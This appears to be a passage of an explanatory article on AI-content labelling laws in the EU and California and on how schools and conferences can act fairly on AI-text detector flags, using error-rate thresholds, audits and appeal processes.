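| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | AI providers mark images, video, audio and text |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Organisations that use AI disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September 2026 | AI providers mark images, video and audio |
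| California rules for large platforms | 1 January 2027 | Platforms detect standard provenance data |
| California rules for capture devices | 1 January 2028 | Makers support provenance data on new devices |

The extra time for AI systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, so the EU's marking duty now covers them as well as newer ones. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to comply and says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. On 20 July, the Commission also approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which apply only once it has formally adopted them in every EU language.

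A bill called SB 1000, which took effect immediately, extended California's AI transparency law to public AI systems of any size. The law previously covered only those with more than a million monthly users. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the experts who led the work on marking for the EU's code call California's rules and the EU's "aligned". But unlike the EU, California doesn't require companies to mark text.

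### Whether the laws deal with false attribution

Both sets of rules would prevent some of the mistakes Meta made. California's law exempts minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and adjusting colour. The hidden mark must now also record whether AI created the content or only altered it. Removing an object with AI isn't on the list of minor changes, so the photographer who removed the speck of dust could still have the photo marked. Article 50 exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. The code offers separate icons for "generated" and "modified" content, because people in user tests found explicit wording clearer.

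The EU's code requires watermarks on plain text longer than 200 tokens but lets companies restrict access to the detectors, since these may "produce misleading or low-confidence results". Companies must still give access to verified experts, including educational organisations. A university might therefore be able to check a student's essay for a watermark when the student can't. Companies must also provide a signed and dated copy of a result on request, which would at least show an appeal panel exactly what the detector found.

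Companies must also say whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or "forensic detection", which means judging content without relying on any mark, as text detectors do. According to the code, forensic methods were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. An accused student could fairly quote that assessment, although it concerns what AI companies must provide and doesn't forbid universities from using text detectors.

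The code's signatories must measure error rates on their own AI's output and on other content, and test whether someone could tamper with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. But the code sets no maximum false positive rate and doesn't require separate results for groups such as second-language writers, for whom repeated phrases or heavy use of AI editing could raise the risk of a false positive.

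Someone whose work carries a false label has few ways to correct it. Organisations that sign the code's section on deepfakes and published text must review well-supported reports of wrong labels and fix any breach of Article 50 without undue delay. The Act mainly addresses unlabelled AI content, so it is less clear that they must remove a false label from human work. California law requires AI companies to collect feedback on how well their checking tools work and to use it in any attempt to improve them, but it doesn't require them to correct individual results. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can sue for the law's penalty of $5,000 per violation.

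California also makes an exception for assistive technology, such as a program that speaks for someone who has lost their voice. Systems designed mainly for this purpose don't have to mark their output until 2029. After that, the hidden mark must identify the content as coming from assistive technology. This could stop a listener from mistaking the speaker for a scam bot, but anyone who checks the recording would also learn that the speaker probably has a disability.

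## How should a decision-maker act on an uncertain flag?

How sure a decision-maker needs to be depends on how much worse a wrong accusation is than a missed case. If a wrong accusation is 20 times worse, the chance that a flag is right should be above 95% before the decision-maker acts on it. The detectors least likely to flag human writing can reach that level where AI use is common. Even then, a flag shows at most that a machine wrote the text, not that the writer broke a rule.

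### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a teacher sees a flag and judges that the essay is machine-written with probability p. Let C₁ be the cost of a wrong accusation and C₂ the cost of a missed case. An accusation has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, because it does this harm only if the student wrote the essay. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pC₂. Accusing the student therefore has the lower expected cost if

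p > C₁ ÷ (C₁ + C₂)

If C₁ is 20 times C₂, the bar for acting on a flag is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. In the earlier example with 10,000 essays, a flag was right 91% of the time, which is below that bar. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 9 wrong flags and 900 correct ones, so a flag would be right 99% of the time.

The table shows the highest false positive rate at which a flag clears the bar, for a detector that catches 90% of AI text.

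| Share of essays that are AI-written | Wrong accusation 2 times as bad | 20 times as bad | 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45% | 0.045% | 0.009% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 4.5% | 0.9% |

The rule's weakness is that it minimises the total harm from errors without limiting the risk to any one person. In the bottom row, half of all essays are AI-written and a wrong accusation is only twice as bad as a miss, so the rule accepts a detector that flags 45% of honest students.

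Nobody has measured these harms, and they depend on what happens after the flag. If an unnecessary conversation does half as much harm as a missed case, a conversation is justified once the probability that the flag is correct exceeds 33%. If a wrongful expulsion does 100 times as much harm as a missed case, the threshold for expulsion is 99%. A website could show a puzzle to a visitor who is probably human but close an account only when it is almost certain that a bot runs it. However, a puzzle that only delays most people may exclude a blind visitor, so it can do much more harm than the operator assumes.

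The decision-maker also needs the probability of the behavior they want to penalize, which can differ from the probability that AI wrote the text. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, applies the rule to a conference that wants to reject papers whose authors let AI do much of the thinking. The example assumes that 40% of authors do this, 40% write their own papers, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags both groups that used AI for the writing, so only two-thirds of the flagged papers are ones the conference wants to reject.

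If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one, the bar for rejection is also two-thirds, so the conference is on the boundary. If the last group makes up 25% instead of 20%, the share falls to 62%, and the conference shouldn't reject papers on the flag alone. A more accurate detector would not help. The shares are guesses, as Jessica acknowledges, but any institution that acts on a flag has to make similar ones.

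### Setting a limit on false positives first

Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap" that directly limits the risk to honest writers. An institution first decides the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. It then finds the score threshold that keeps each detector within that rate on a sample of human texts, and compares how much AI text the detectors miss at those thresholds. This comparison works even though a score of 0.7 may mean something different on each detector.

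The table shows the share of AI passages that each detector missed, with ranges across four AI models.

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | Over 99% | Over 99% | 97–98% |

GPTZero performed well when the cap on wrongly flagged human passages was 1%, but it caught no AI text when the cap was 0.5%. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, so it needed a stricter setting to meet the lower cap. In a sample of 1,992 passages, the difference between 0.7% and 0.5% is about four passages. A buyer should therefore not rule out a product on this result alone, especially as later versions of GPTZero flagged fewer human texts in other tests.

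Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their sample was too small to enforce it. One wrong flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, which is what Pangram and Originality.ai recorded under that cap. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets a 0.01% cap, an institution would need to test it on about 30,000 human texts without a wrong flag.

An institution can use a cap to choose a detector and a threshold. It still needs the cost rule to decide what a flag justifies, because the chance that a flag is right also depends on the share of essays that are AI-written.

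### Asking a second detector

A second detector's agreement adds little evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested all wrongly flagged the same 20% or so of the TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3%. After one detector had flagged one of those essays, running the other six would only have made a false accusation look better supported.

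Some detectors make errors independently of each other. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open version of Pangram and a detector called Binoculars both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million human-written web pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. These two detectors work differently, whereas many of the seven in the 2023 test relied on predictable wording. But two detectors could still share mistakes on a group of writers too small to affect such a large total.

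In the example with 10,000 essays, the first detector catches 900 AI essays and wrongly flags 90 human ones. Suppose the school acts only if a second detector agrees, and this detector also catches 90% of AI essays. The two detectors then both flag 810 AI essays. For a double flag to be right at least 95% of the time, the second detector must clear about 50 of the 90 honest students. If its errors are independent of the first detector's and it flags 1% of human essays, it will clear about 89 of them. If it repeats two-thirds of the first detector's mistakes, 60 students remain flagged and a double flag is right only 93% of the time. In both cases, the school misses 190 AI essays instead of 100.

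Tests on images show the same trade-off between false positives and missed AI images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested three detectors on 4,000 images. If a flag from any one of them counted, the false positive rate was 20.7%. It fell to 1.7% when two had to agree and to zero when all three did. But in a smaller test, requiring the two most dissimilar detectors to agree caught only 15 of 200 AI images.

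### Checking error rates by group and task

An overall cap can hide a high error rate for one group, such as second-language writers. Garland therefore proposes that universities audit a detector before they use it:

1. Collect work that students are known to have written themselves, sorted by features such as first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment.
2. Run the detector on each group's work and record the false positive rate.
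3. Generate AI texts for the same assignments and report how many the detector catches.
4. Repeat this for each type of assignment.
5. Set thresholds separately for each combination, and don't use the detector where it fails the audit.

Garland does not say how many texts this would take. Six student groups and four types of assignment make 24 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1% in each, a university would need about 300 human-written texts per combination with none flagged, or 7,200 in total. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need about 72,000.

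A smaller audit could easily mislead. If the true rate were 1% everywhere and the university tested 100 texts per combination, there would be an 86% chance that at least one combination would show a rate of 3% or more by luck alone. Universities could pool their results, but only if they used the same version and settings of the detector.

Different thresholds for different groups would also be hard to defend. A university would have to treat two identical essays differently because of the writers' first languages, and some students might misstate theirs to get the more lenient threshold. It would be simpler to stop using the detector on any type of assignment where some group faces a high error rate, which protects that group without asking anyone to disclose their group.

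### Evidence that doesn't come from the text

Even Turnitin warns that its detector should "not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Additional evidence is useful to the extent that it would differ between honest and dishonest students. If a flag is right 91% of the time, the odds of AI use are about 10 to 1. The 95% bar requires about 20 to 1, so the new evidence must at least double the odds.

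Suppose the teacher asks the student to explain the essay, and 60% of students who used AI can't do so, compared with 10% of honest students. Nobody has measured the real shares. With these numbers, a poor explanation multiplies the odds that the student used AI by six, which is easily enough to meet the threshold. But if 30% of honest students also fail, because they are nervous or are answering in a second language, a poor explanation only doubles the odds. The teacher should ask soon after the student hands in the work, because even an honest writer may struggle to explain a sentence after four months. A student who used AI can also study the essay beforehand, so a good explanation doesn't prove who wrote it.

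Hao recommends assigning both homework and supervised writing so that teachers can compare them. The comparison can reveal large differences, although people write differently under time pressure. Drafts can also help. ABA Journal describes a law student who kept extensive records and instructor feedback from eight weeks of work on a brief. The school dropped its case against the student. Teachers should let students use drafts to clear themselves but should not count missing drafts against them, because many honest writers have no convincing record of their work.

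Human review protects the accused only if reviewers form their own view, because a reviewer who simply follows the score adds no new evidence. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. It cites an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were wrong. That experiment concerned judgments of quality, so misconduct panels may behave differently.

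To keep a flag from biasing reviewers, an institution could have them read flagged and unflagged essays together and write down their opinions before they see any scores. Suspicion can harm applicants even when no one accuses them, and without an accusation they have nothing to appeal. In the study by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they thought were more likely to be AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for GPTZero's verdict and an automated measure of quality.

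After a formal accusation, any appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision. A court found that Adelphi University lacked this safeguard, among others. The accused also needs to see the full detector report and have time to respond. Some people are too frightened or busy to appeal, so the right to appeal can't justify a low standard of evidence at the start.

### The case for switching detectors off

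Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) gives several reasons for disabling the tool besides its well-known estimate of 750 wrong flags a year. Turnitin had switched the tool on with less than 24 hours' notice and did not explain in detail how the tool produced its results. Vanderbilt also worried about bias against non-native speakers, and about the privacy of student work if staff used other companies' detectors. It advised staff to set clear rules, talk to students and use more in-class writing.

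Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, lists six other American universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that had banned its use in misconduct cases. Washington State had run 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in autumn 2024, and Davis estimates that a 1% error rate would have produced almost 1,485 wrong flags. This estimate, like Vanderbilt's, is somewhat too high because it treats every piece of work as human-written.

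Davis also reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of hearings about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. So instructors often brought cases that could not succeed, and students had to go through a hearing anyway, though the findings don't show that those students were innocent.

Some staff objected to losing the detector. A post on the university's faculty forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, argues that the university had already banned accusations based only on the detector. Some instructors used a flag as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier work, and the university removed the detector in the middle of a semester. Refusing cases without other evidence would have prevented those failed hearings and let instructors keep the detector.

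*SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some South African universities have dropped detectors, while many say that a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence. The University of Kansas calls Turnitin's result "information, not an indictment" in *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*.

Some universities leave Turnitin for reasons other than false positives. The University of Southampton is ending its contract because the company intends to train AI on students' work, according to the university's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin*. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster are also leaving. University College London is reviewing its use of Turnitin over the same training plans, according to *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times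 Higher Education, 2026).

Another argument for switching detectors off is that determined cheats can evade them. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, and the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. Yet GPTZero flagged 38% of the older human abstracts that a model had only edited, and Pangram flagged more. Jabarian and Imas tested another humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram missed at most 5% of its output in any category, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. How much a detector deters cheating therefore depends on both the detector and the humanizer.

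Teachers can still suspect students after a university switches off its AI detector. A teacher may rely on instinct instead, or paste the essay into a free chatbot, and both can be far less accurate than a good detector. A university that drops its detector needs to rule out these substitutes and change its assignments. Otherwise it could have more false accusations and no record of how teachers arrived at them.

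### A detector as a first screen

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram to screen about 970 position papers, which argue for a point of view. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Pangram divided each paper into short passages, and the paper's score was the share of passages that it classed as AI-generated. The organisers rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal:

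- 77 papers scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80%, and there were other concerns about an author's submissions.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and the authors had said that they didn't use AI or hadn't declared any use.

Authors of another 123 papers, which scored between 80% and 90%, could appeal by providing a version history.

The organisers checked for false positives on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or more. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%, though larger tests of Pangram suggest it is much lower. A rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere, so a wrongful rejection does less harm than a wrongful expulsion, and the organisers could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

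The treatment of the 22 papers is harder to justify. An author who used no AI, but whose writing Pangram misclassified, would truthfully deny using it. The organisers treated that denial as a reason to reject the paper at a lower detector score and without an appeal. This makes sense only if the detector is almost never wrong at that score, which such an author would dispute.

The appeal process also assumed that authors had used AI. The organisers asked them to identify versions of the paper from before and after the AI edits, which someone who hadn't used AI couldn't do. The organisers said they might consider equivalent evidence, but put the burden of proof on authors. A fairer screen would let everyone it flags respond and accept several kinds of evidence.

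### Legal duties and accessible alternatives

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, for example with explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for human involvement and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A student could make a similar argument against a panel that almost always follows an AI detector's score, though the case did not concern detectors. Losing an important account might count as a significant effect, but having to complete an extra CAPTCHA is unlikely to.

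Public universities in the United States must respect the constitutional right to due process, and a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal advises accused students to consider whether their university violated it. Private universities mainly have to follow their own rules and contracts.

Disability law matters most for CAPTCHAs and personhood checks. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires public bodies and many businesses to make reasonable changes for disabled people, though courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many online shops to make their identification and security functions accessible.

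A site could email a code to visitors who can use neither a visual nor an audio puzzle, or let staff approve them. A personhood scheme could accept a document or someone vouching for the person instead of a scan. People must be able to find these options before the check locks them out, and staff must answer quickly enough for someone to buy a ticket or claim a benefit in time.

If software passes the main check 5% of the time and the alternative 30% of the time, attackers will choose the alternative. The operator could limit how much a new account can post or buy in its first days. It should apply those limits to all new accounts, because limiting only people who took the alternative would give disabled people worse service.
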